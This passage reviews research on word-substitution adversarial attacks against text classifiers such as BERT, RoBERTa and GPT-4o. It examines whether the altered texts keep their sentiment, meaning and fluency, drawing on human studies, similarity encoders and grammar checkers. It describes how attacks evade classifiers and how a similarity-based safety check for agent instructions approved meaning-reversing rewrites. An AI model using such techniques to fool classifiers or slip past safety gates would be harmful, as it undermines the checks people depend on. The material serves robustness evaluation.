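An automatic attack may change a review's sentiment because its filters are crude. A person knows which words carry the sentiment and might avoid this problem. To find out, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, recruited 43 crowd workers to attack a classifier by hand. The classifier was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which the researchers had trained on IMDB reviews to 93.8% accuracy.

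The workers completed four tasks, with four texts in each. They first wrote film reviews, then wrote reviews meant to fool the classifier. In the third task, they received existing IMDB reviews and replaced words one at a time, with no rules about meaning. The fourth task was the same, except that they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. They could not add or delete words. After every change, the page showed how the classifier's prediction had changed and used colors to mark the words that influenced it most. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes before moving on to the next review.

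The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of the reviews without rules and on 49% of 170 reviews with rules. Researchers with experience in language processing did even worse on the final task. Mozes and colleagues then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had a separate group of people rate every version. These raters scored either sentiment or naturalness from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.55 raters per text.

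| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Successful texts that kept the sentiment | Average shift in sentiment rating | Average loss of naturalness | Texts with more grammar errors than the original | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 1.15 | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 0.33 | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
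| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.47 | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

The naturalness and query columns cover only successful texts that kept their sentiment. A negative naturalness loss means raters found the altered reviews slightly more natural than the originals.

People were clearly worse than the automatic attacks at preserving sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all reviews on which the attacker fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment readers saw. This share is about 92% for TextFooler and 28% for the crowd workers. The crowd workers' 58% is based on only 83 successful texts, but even with a margin of error of about 11 points, it is well below the rates for the automatic attacks.

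The workers' failed attempts suggest why, since 90% of the altered reviews that did not fool the classifier kept their sentiment. Swapping words did not in itself change the sentiment much, and the changes were concentrated in the reviews whose label flipped. Many workers seem to have changed the classifier's label to "positive" by making the review more positive. The page encouraged this by showing how every edit affected the classifier's output but not how a reader would react. An automatic attack receives the same feedback, but its similarity filters can reject some of the worst replacements.

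A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), examined which words the attackers had replaced. About 23% of the words people chose had a positive or negative value in a sentiment dictionary, compared with 16.5% for BAE and just under 22% for SememePSO. People also used more common replacements than the automatic attacks did. The analysis covers only texts that kept their sentiment, so it doesn't explain why the other 42% of the workers' successful attacks failed to preserve it.

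The workers' successful texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any automatic attack. An automatic grammar checker found an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews, 11.2 in the workers' versions and 15.0 in BAE's. The other three attacks' versions averaged between 11.0 and 11.7 errors.

Mozes and colleagues emphasize efficiency most, because the workers needed only 10.9 queries on average, while some automatic attacks needed thousands. However, this count leaves out the queries used to color the words, about one per word. For an IMDB review of average length, that adds more than 200 queries, which brings the total close to BAE's 293. The workers still needed far fewer queries than the genetic attack and SememePSO, but the average participant spent 111 minutes on four reviews in the fourth task.

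### A label or a strength

To calculate how often sentiment was preserved, Mozes and colleagues counted a text as negative if its average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 was below 3, and as positive if it was above 3. A review that drops from 4.8 to 3.2 after an attack therefore counts as preserved, although most of the enthusiasm is gone. One that slips from 3.2 to 2.8 counts as reversed, although readers would barely notice the change. The average shift in rating avoids this problem. It was 0.28 points for TextFooler and 1.15 for the crowd workers, whose texts did worse by both measures.

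Mozes and colleagues dropped 80 texts whose average rating was exactly 3. A rating of 3 can mean that raters found the review mixed, or that they disagreed and their scores canceled out. Either way, if the original review had a clear sentiment, the altered version has lost it, which is the failure the test is meant to detect. Leaving these texts out makes the preservation rates higher than if they were counted as failures, especially for any attack that produced many of them.

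In this experiment, readers' ratings of unaltered reviews mostly agreed with the dataset's labels. The correlation between the label and the average rating was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In this study, 82% of BAE's texts kept their sentiment, but participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues labeled only 55.4% of them correctly. Length probably explains much of this gap, because the survey's reviews were much shorter than IMDB's and a long review usually repeats its verdict. Raters still gave one hostile review the lowest possible score after TextFooler had changed "dullest movies" to "neatest movies".

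### Checks from 2024 to 2026

Guo and colleagues recently found the same difference between short and long texts in a human check of their attack, LBA, which uses only the classifier's output labels. They altered each of 50 MR sentences and 50 IMDB reviews with LBA and four other label-only attacks on BERT, then asked 10 volunteers to label the results. They also used GPT-4o, as an automatic substitute for human judges, to label altered texts from the same five attacks.

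| Attack | MR, volunteers | MR, GPT-4o | IMDB, volunteers | IMDB, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 62.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 61.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 66.1% | 88.6% | 88.8% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 62.4% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| LBA | 70.4% | 66.2% | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that LBA fools the classifier while preserving the original meaning. That is plausible for IMDB, where the 90.6% rate is about as high as the rate for unaltered reviews in the larger survey. It is hard to accept for MR, where nearly three in ten of the volunteers' labels were wrong. The study reports no human score for unaltered texts, so the size of the attack's effect is uncertain, but GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly.

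The volunteers' figures also cannot establish that LBA is the best of the five on MR. Its lead over LeapAttack is 2.9 points, or about one and a half sentences out of 50. Having ten volunteers read the same 50 sentences reduces the effect of individual mistakes but does not enlarge the sample. If each volunteer labeled all five versions of a review, a clear version could have influenced how they read a garbled one.

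A check in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) is smaller still. The paper concerns a different kind of attack, in which someone slips altered texts into a classifier's training data so that the classifier later mislabels any text written in a certain style. Seven workers labeled 20 film-review texts per attack as positive, negative or unclear. Their majority label agreed with the dataset on 92.9% of the unaltered texts. The researchers discarded texts with missing answers, and 92.9% matches 13 out of 14, so a single text would change the result by about seven percentage points.

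Even so, some gaps in that study are too large to be noise, and they show that similarity scores are poor predictors of whether a text still has its labeled sentiment. An older attack that inserts a trigger into the text had a sentence-encoder similarity score of 0.82, but only 69.2% of its texts had the sentiment they were labeled with. One version of the paper's own method, which paraphrases the whole text, scored 0.56, and all of its texts kept their sentiment.

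Irony is a hard case for any label test because readers must see past the literal words. *IAE* (2024) attacks classifiers of Chinese shopping and restaurant reviews by making the reviews ironic. Four students labeled a mixture of 100 altered and 100 unaltered reviews, and a fifth person broke ties. Their labels were correct for 86% of the altered reviews, a slightly lower share than for the unaltered ones.

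Other recent work doesn't check whether the original labels still apply. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, the GAversary attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowers it to 27.6%. GAversary changes almost twice as many words as BAE and sets no minimum similarity for its replacements. All the quality measures are automatic, so it is unclear how many of the classifier's "errors" were correct labels for reviews whose sentiment had changed.

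GPT-4o's results suggest that a language model might also be able to judge the label, which challenges the view of Xu and colleagues that only people can. In every row of the table, GPT-4o and the volunteers are within about four points of each other, although the volunteers labeled a different batch of texts, from attacks with a larger query budget. But Guo and colleagues also attacked a small version of GPT-4o and changed its label on 71.7% of MR sentences and 50.7% of Yelp reviews. So when a language model's label for an altered text differs from the original, the sentiment may have changed, or the attack may have fooled the model too.

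Automatic screening can still save people work if they make the final decision. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) proposes this for Tibetan, with automatic filters first and human annotators afterwards. It cites AdvGLUE, a widely used test set of adversarial texts, whose creators found that about 90% of the texts from automatic attacks either changed the meaning or left annotators divided. Under the proposed rule for Tibetan, annotators score each altered text from 1 to 5 for how acceptable it is as a version of the original, and it enters the test set only if every annotator gives it a 4 or a 5.

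## Does the changed text keep its meaning?

Semantic similarity is harder to check than sentiment because a judge has to compare two texts instead of labeling one. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed a film review's phrase "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The new sentence passed every filter in the attack, though its meaning had clearly changed. Each kind of automatic score that attacks use to reject such changes fails in a different way.

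### What the automatic measures compare

The simplest measures count the words or characters that two texts share. One version divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" share three words out of five, for a score of 0.6. "The food was good" and "We enjoyed the meal" share one word out of seven, for a score of 0.14. The measure scores a reversal of meaning far higher than a paraphrase. BLEU, METEOR and chrF, which come from machine translation research, are more elaborate measures of the same kind. Morris and colleagues note that they take little compute but agree with human judgment less well than sentence encoders do. The share of words changed, which most attack papers report, is also in this group.

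Word-embedding similarity, even with counter-fitted embeddings, ignores the sentence around the word. Jin and colleagues report a typical TextFooler error of this kind, in which "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Both verbs can describe evidence that something happened, but "testify" cannot mean displaying an object. The measure also scores each swap separately, so it cannot detect when many small changes in meaning add up to a large one.

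The Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, and a version of BERT trained for the task reaches 0.87. But the two sentences in a benchmark pair differ in many ways, while an attack's output copies nearly all of the original, so the encoder has to react to a few changed words. Morris (2020) points out in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that a single swap moves the score less in a long input than in a short one.

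| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | shared words or characters | a reversal that changes one word |
| Word-embedding similarity | a word and its replacement | a replacement with the wrong sense for the sentence |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | whole texts or long stretches | a small change that matters a great deal |

### Number of swaps or kind of swap?

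Across three classifiers and five datasets, the average sentence similarity that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler is lower where the attack changes more words. A straight line fits the 15 averages closely (r² = 0.94) and falls by about 0.018 for each extra percentage point of changed words. The line predicts a similarity of 0.79 when 10% of the words are changed, and the two averages closest to that point are 0.80 and 0.79.

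This doesn't prove that the encoder ignores meaning. All 15 averages come from one attack, which always draws its replacements from the same embeddings. The quality of the replacements may have varied little while their number varied a lot, so a score that depends on both could appear to depend only on the number. A better test would keep the number of replacements fixed and vary their kind.

The encoders do poorly on individual examples of that test. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) reports that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly more than the 0.89 it gives "good" and "tasty". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows the same kind of mistake in a newer encoder, SONAR. Two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the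 other with "may very well be available", score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98.

### How many replacements are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on a large scale. They first used WordNet, the dictionary database behind the PWWS attack, to sort replacement words into kinds. WordNet lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its synonym in that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and its synonyms in that sense include "urge". PWWS draws on all the senses, so it may change the sentence to "I highly urge it".

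Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts in which the PWWS attack had fooled a BERT classifier. Of the attack's 26,600 word replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, and 3.8% were different forms of the word, such as a noun for a verb. In an appendix table that classifies the same replacements again, only 16.2% are synonyms in the right sense, partly because the table adds a category for replacements of no recognized kind.

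Other attacks do not use a dictionary, so Chiang and Lee also built candidate sets of 30 words from each of their usual sources. On average, the sets contained:

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
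| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Fewer than one in four of the embedding sets would contain a synonym with the right sense, assuming no set held more than one. For example, the embeddings produced "Clandestine", "Undercover" and "Soldier" for "Private" in a headline about a private team of rocketeers.

These data are news texts from AG News, which classifiers sort by topic, so they aren't direct evidence about reviews. But an appendix gives similar results for the words TextFooler actually swapped in two review datasets. Right-sense synonyms made up 0.9% of its swaps on SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDB, compared with 0.8% on AG News.

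The counts probably understate how many replacements a reader would accept. A program guessed which sense each original word had, and a wrong guess can make a good synonym count as a bad one. WordNet also leaves out some suitable replacements. In the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", BERT proposed "announces", which fits well, but WordNet does not list it as a synonym of "sets". Chiang and Lee acknowledge that WordNet has flaws but treat its synonyms as a minimum requirement, because a word outside the list is less likely to preserve the meaning. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it cannot give a precise percentage of replacements that keep the meaning.

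### Can the filters separate good replacements from bad ones?

A poor candidate set would do little harm if the filters removed the bad words. Chiang and Lee tested how well the word-embedding filter's similarity threshold could separate synonyms with the right sense from each other kind of replacement. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and, by their account, 0.5 for guessing.

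The threshold worked almost perfectly against antonyms (0.98) and well against random words (0.90 for common words and 0.92 for rare ones), but much less well against wrong-sense synonyms (0.63). Against different forms of the same word, it did worse than guessing (0.43), because embeddings place "recommends" closer to "recommend" than they place "commend". Raising the threshold therefore removes true synonyms before inflections, which often break the grammar.

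To test the sentence-encoder filter, Chiang and Lee took the positions where TextFooler had changed a news text and swapped in one kind of word at a time, making from one to ten swaps. They measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, over the same 15-word stretch that TextFooler uses. The score fell as the number of swaps rose, but for any given number, the different kinds of replacement had similar scores. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and wrong-sense synonyms about as high as right-sense ones. Even random common words scored roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. All the scores were higher still when Chiang and Lee compared whole texts instead of 15-word stretches.

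This experiment supports the suspicion raised by the r² of 0.94, because with the number of swaps fixed, the score carried little information about whether a replacement was any good. Larger and newer encoders gave similar results. Two small models trained on human similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but Chiang and Lee found that at least one of them still confused the two kinds of synonym.

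Morris is more optimistic about the Universal Sentence Encoder. He attacked the encoder itself by replacing three words in a text with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. In a review that began "it may please those who love movies that blare with pop songs", the attack changed "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The similarity was 0.92, above the 0.88 that TextFooler requires, and the classifier still labeled the review negative. The changed review would pass a test of sentiment even though its meaning is different.

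Morris found such failures less than half as often as ordinary successful attacks at the same threshold, and concluded that most errors in the literature may really be the classifier's. But his attack needs three words with antonyms in WordNet that fit the context, and many short sentences don't have three. A synonym for the wrong sense of a word is much easier to find and also changes the meaning. In his test, the Universal Sentence Encoder beat BERTScore on all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. On MR sentences, though, the margin was tiny. With BERT as the classifier, the scores were 0.383 and 0.382, where 1 is best. His description of BERTScore as nearly ineffectual would apply almost equally to the encoder there.

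### Asking people about each swap

Since the scores are unreliable, the best evidence comes from readers. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, collected word swaps that four attacks had made against BERT on news texts and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 word pairs without context (ten workers per pair) and another 100 swaps within an 11-word stretch of the text (five workers per swap).

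When workers judged a change in context, the page showed the two text fragments one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement with the claim "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, word pair alone | Share above 5 | Average, in context | Share above 5 |
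|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

Even TextFooler, the best of the four, averages below "neutral". PWWS matches it on word pairs without context but scores much lower in context, as one would expect from an attack that picks real synonyms in the wrong sense. BAE has the strictest sentence-encoder threshold, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.936, but by far the lowest ratings, probably because it masks the original word before BERT predicts a replacement.

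Only about 1% of TextFooler's swaps were right-sense synonyms in WordNet, but workers accepted 24% of its swaps in context. The two measures are close for PWWS, with 16% to 20% of swaps counted as right-sense synonyms and 13% accepted by workers.

These results differ greatly from TextFooler's own test, in which judges gave its altered MR sentences an average of 0.91 out of 1. Much of the gap comes from the question, because Jin and colleagues asked only how similar the two sentences were. Judges can reasonably call two texts similar if they share nine words in ten, even when the tenth reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues first made this objection. They asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the average rating for both attacks they tested was well below "agree". Hauser and colleagues add that people comparing two long documents won't check the details unless they are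 shown what changed.

A trial run by Hauser and colleagues shows how much the wording of the task matters. They had included "good" and "bad" as an attention check, and many workers agreed that replacing one with the other preserved the meaning. The workers seem to have judged whether both words could fill the same gap. The researchers then added a note with this example to the instructions.

Their method may instead overstate how much the meaning changes. A worker who sees one highlighted word in an 11-word fragment judges that word more severely than a customer reading the whole review would. If a reviewer calls a meal "tasty", "delicious" and "superb", changing one of the three to "adequate" changes the fragment's meaning far more than the review's.

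The ratings also offer some support for automatic scores. Across all 400 swaps in context, the chance that workers accepted a swap rose with both word similarity and sentence similarity. But the sample mixes four attacks with very different rules, so part of the trend may exist only because TextFooler, which requires similar words, makes better swaps than BAE, which doesn't. Hauser and colleagues also caution that the two scores are related, so plotting one alone can mislead.

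### From single swaps to whole attacks

An attack usually changes several words. To estimate how many successful attacks keep the meaning, Hauser and colleagues call a swap valid if its average rating is above a threshold such as 5, and an attack valid if all its swaps are valid. "Valid" here refers only to meaning, not to sentiment or fluency.

Let q be the probability that a single swap is valid. If swaps are independent, a text with two swaps is valid with probability q × q, and a text with i swaps with probability qⁱ. Let p(i) be the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. Adding up over all possible numbers of swaps gives

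p(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler in context, q is 0.24, and the probability shrinks quickly:

| Swaps in the text | Probability that all are valid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.08% |

With each attack's actual distribution of swaps, the formula gives about 4% valid attacks for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The claim that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these figures.

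This estimate depends almost entirely on the texts with few swaps. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 26% of its successful Yelp texts and 11% of its news texts differed from the original by one or two words. Texts with three or more swaps can add at most about one percentage point to the total, so most of the 4% has to come from texts with one or two. The value of q is also uncertain by about eight points either way, because it is based on 100 swaps. For texts with three swaps, that alone gives a range from 0.4% to 3.3%.

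The independence assumption is the weakest part of Hauser and colleagues' estimate. They admit that it is false but argue that it makes the estimate too generous. They say readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is fine alone, which is plausible. They also say most attacks choose the final swap for its similarity to the original, which is less convincing. When a text has only one swap, that swap is the final one, so the text's chance of being valid should be higher than the average q, and such texts account for much of the total.

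They also leave out differences between texts, which are a reason to expect a higher figure. Some texts are easier to attack well because their key words have close synonyms. Suppose each swap is valid with probability 0.44 in half of all texts and 0.04 in the other half. The average is still 0.24, but the chance that three swaps are all valid rises to (0.44³ + 0.04³)/2, or 4.3%, about three times the 1.4% in the table. In the extreme case, where a text's swaps are either all valid or all invalid, the chance stays at 24% for any number of swaps.

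Judgments of whole texts avoid this assumption. Herel and colleagues had five fluent English speakers rate, on a four-point scale, whether 100 altered texts per dataset had a similar meaning to the originals. A text passed if its average rating was at least 2.5. For TextFooler with its usual encoder, 43% of altered texts passed on Rotten Tomatoes sentences (the MR dataset) and 8% on Yelp reviews. These shares are the paper's "real" success rate divided by its ordinary one.

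The Yelp result is close to the estimate of Hauser and colleagues, but the Rotten Tomatoes result is about ten times higher. In a Rotten Tomatoes sentence of average length, the attack changed between two and three words. If swaps are independent, each would need a roughly 0.73 probability of passing, not 0.24, for 43% of such texts to pass. Part of this gap arises because Herel and colleagues went back to asking about similarity, which is a softer question. Even so, the estimate by Hauser and colleagues that 96% of altered texts lose their meaning looks too high for short film-review sentences. For longer reviews, both methods show that very few altered texts keep their meaning. The pattern for sentiment is the opposite, perhaps because the attack can damage more words in a longer review.

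### Encoders that track meaning better

Herel and colleagues argue that the usual encoders place words with opposite meanings close together because they learn mainly from the contexts in which words appear. Their alternative, the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder, uses classifiers trained on labeled data, in which "good" and "bad" lead to different labels.

The encoder combines seven small, fast classifiers that the researchers selected from more than 40. The classifiers were trained on tasks such as judging sentiment, recognizing emotions, sorting programming questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each classifier turns the text into a list of numbers, and the encoder averages the seven lists. An altered text passes if the cosine similarity between its average and the original's is above 0.95. "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" now score 0.63, while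 "good" and "tasty" score 0.95.

In place of the standard filter in TextFooler, the new encoder raised the share of altered texts that kept their meaning for the five judges:

| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore | Semantics-Preserving-Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 43% | 42% | 69% |
| Yelp | 8% | 8% | 42% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 39% | 57% | 70% |
| Offensive tweets | 27% | 29% | 45% |

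The attack's success rate fell only a little, from 96.4% to 89.0% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 90.5% to 87.4% on Yelp. Two of the seven classifiers were trained on Yelp reviews and on SST-2, which draws on the same Rotten Tomatoes sentences, so the encoder had an advantage on the review datasets. The gains on tweets are better evidence that the method works on other data.

Still, the "tasty" example raises doubt about what the encoder measures. A film can't be tasty, and the two sentences are alike mainly in being favorable. An encoder that learned from sentiment labels may preserve a review's sentiment better than its content, and so help more with human prediction consistency than with semantic similarity. More than half of the altered Yelp reviews still failed the judges' test.

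Encoders have continued to improve, though unevenly. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that some models could distinguish a negation from harmless extra words, while others could not. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested nine encoder setups on the kind of instructions that software agents follow. A safety check meant to catch rewrites that alter an instruction accepted all 56 harmful rewrites, including one with a similarity of 0.96 that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug".

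Frias traces the problem to the same confusion between wording and meaning. A reversal of a sentence's meaning usually changes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase changes nearly all of them. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase above the reversal about 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is encouraging for word substitution attacks, whose outputs always overlap heavily with the original. But the best similarity threshold shifted a lot with the amount of overlap, typically by 0.26, so a fixed minimum would still let errors through. The test also had only ten pairs of each type, and its reversals are more obvious than the wrong-sense synonyms that cause most of the meaning errors in attacks.

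### High scores and low ratings in BeamAttack

BLEURT, a similarity measure trained on human ratings of machine-written text, doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved either. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* describes an attack that replaces words using a masked language model, and may also delete words, to produce several versions that fool the classifier. The attack then returns the version with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original. On fact-checking texts, it fooled the strongest of three classifiers essentially every time, with an average BLEURT score of 0.84 and a character similarity of 0.97.

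Human judges in a 2024 competition found that 7% of a sample of these texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. This was the lowest score of any team in that round. The researchers suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense, but some came from replacing words. For example, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

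The sample consisted only of fact-checking texts, and 96% of them targeted a classifier that had been trained on adversarial examples, which tends to force an attack into heavier changes. One wrong name or date also turns a factual claim into a different claim, while a film review can lose a detail and still make most of its points. The 7% is therefore probably too low an estimate for attacks on sentiment classifiers, but the gap between the BLEURT scores and the judges' verdicts is a reason for caution about any attack that picks its outputs by an automatic score.

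## Does the changed text still read as natural English?

Language fluency, the third criterion, combines four separate properties, and a text can have some of them without the others.

### Grammar, fluency, naturalness and suspicion

A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language, and fluent if people can read it without stumbling. It is natural if someone writing in that setting could plausibly have chosen those words. Suspicion is a reader's impression that a machine has altered the text, so it depends on the reader's expectations as well as the wording.

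Grammaticality, fluency and naturalness are different properties. "The soup the chef the owner hired made was cold" is grammatical, but most people have to read it twice. "Me and my wife loved it" breaks a textbook rule, yet it is fluent and natural in a restaurant review. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical and easy to read, but a reviewer would be unlikely to write it.

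How suspicious a text seems to readers doesn't follow neatly from its other properties. Morris and colleagues asked ten judges to label film-review sentences as real or computer-altered, and Tonni, Faustini and Dras report some of the votes in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025). Nine judges accepted as real a TextFooler sentence in which "something really rather special" had become "something really rather singular", and nine also accepted the original. But five thought a computer had altered a genuine sentence about "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". Tonni and colleagues suggest that its unusual words made the judges wary.

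### What grammar checkers miss

The usual automatic test of grammar is LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules for English. It also uses word statistics to flag rare sequences and a language model to catch commonly confused words. An attack can reject any replacement that adds an error flagged by LanguageTool.

Chiang and Lee tested how well LanguageTool detects incorrect verb forms. They took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put the verbs in the wrong form, for example by changing "takes" to "take" or past-tense verbs to "-ing" forms. On average, they changed 4.37 verbs per text, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors, about 22% as many.

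Attacks that use the checker can exploit this gap. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that includes LanguageTool and requires much closer synonyms. This attack often replaces a word with another form of the same word, because such changes easily pass the similarity tests, and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. In an example from Chiang and Lee, it changed "turmoil in world oil market" to "turmoil in world oil marketed". They conclude that such outputs reveal a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

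### Scoring fluency with a language model

A language model can score any sentence without rules. It estimates the probability P(s) of a sentence s by multiplying together the probabilities of its words in context. Every extra word makes the product smaller, so the raw figure favors short sentences. Xu and colleagues therefore take the logarithm and divide it by a factor that grows with the number of words, |s|:

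acceptability = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / (5 + 1))^0.8

The change in fluency is measured with a language model called XLNet, by subtracting the original text's score from the altered text's. A negative result means that the altered text is less fluent.

Suppose a seven-word review has a log probability of −30. The factor is (12/6)^0.8, or about 1.74, so the score is −30/1.74, or −17.2. If one odd replacement lowers the log probability to −40, the score falls by 5.7 to −23.0. In a 215-word review, the average length in IMDB, the factor is about 17.8, so the same loss of 10 lowers the score by only 0.6. Yet a reader who notices the odd word may be put off just as much in the longer review.

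On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, the measure separated good attacks from very bad ones. TextFooler's texts scored 1.8 below the originals when the classifier's accuracy was 86.5%, and 2.9 below when it was 73.6%. Texts from FGM, a gradient-based attack, scored 25.9 below the originals even at its mildest level. The scores also agreed well with the naturalness ratings that Xu and colleagues collected from crowd workers for the three best attacks. The workers rated TextFooler's strongest-level texts slightly more natural than the originals.

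The measure can still fail badly. Against one classifier, DeepFool's altered reviews scored 0.5 higher than the originals, even though they kept almost none of the original wording and Xu and colleagues describe the attack's output as incoherent.

The researchers had first tried a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English. It rated "word salad", a string of words that makes no sense, as very acceptable. The model had probably seen few texts like these in training, so its judgment was unreliable. A sentiment classifier can fail on altered text for the same reason.

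### Errors that people rarely make

Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool on original and altered versions of the same reviews. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. The genetic attack's texts all came from IMDB, where TextFooler's figure was 52.8%, so the difference in data does not explain the gap. TextFooler added errors to 61.2% of Yelp reviews and 28.3% of MR sentences, as one would expect, since it changes many more words in a longer text.

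The kinds of error are more revealing than the totals. Across 3,115 altered texts from both attacks, several kinds were more than ten times as common as in the originals:

| Error | Count in originals | Count in altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "don't really want to knew" |
| pronoun directly before an "-ing" verb | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting" |
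| "a" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| wrong verb form after words like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares friday" |
| wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does a ok operating" |

A hurried reviewer might drop an apostrophe or misspell "definitely", but a fluent speaker almost never writes "want to knew". A text with one error of the second kind may therefore look stranger than a text with five ordinary typos, even though it would score better on a simple count of errors.

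The 50% and 32% are probably too low, because LanguageTool misses many verb errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar shortfall. When people in their survey saw an altered review beside its original, they reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of altered reviews.

### How often readers suspect tampering

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues is also the largest test of suspicion. The nine attacks produced more than 25,000 altered reviews, and the 378 participants saw a sample of over 3,000 texts, including unaltered ones. The survey had three parts:

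1. Participants read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time in mixed order. They marked each as written by a human or altered by a computer, and picked out the words they thought had changed in any they suspected.
2. They read four more altered reviews and were told how many words to find in each.
3. They compared the reviews from the second part with their originals, looking for new grammar errors and changes of meaning.

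Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. If both kinds count equally, they were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Morris and colleagues found almost exactly the same accuracy in their smaller test.

When participants knew how many words to look for, they found 52.38% of the altered words. Without the number they found 45.28%, counting only reviews they already suspected. The reviews in the second part had roughly a quarter of their words changed, so participants did about twice as well as a reader picking words at random.

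The results varied a good deal by attack:

| Attack | Reviews suspected | Altered words found, number known | Reviews with new grammar errors, according to readers | Clarity (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 46.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% | 3.06 |
| BAE | 50.6% | 45.3% | 29.0% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.9% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 59.1% | 57.8% | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 2.72 |
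| BERT-Attack | 63.9% | 44.3% | 55.4% | 2.40 |
| Kuleshov | 63.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 65.5% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 2.26 |
| SememePSO | 68.5% | 54.7% | 39.1% | 2.34 |
| Unaltered reviews | 21.43% | | | 3.44 |

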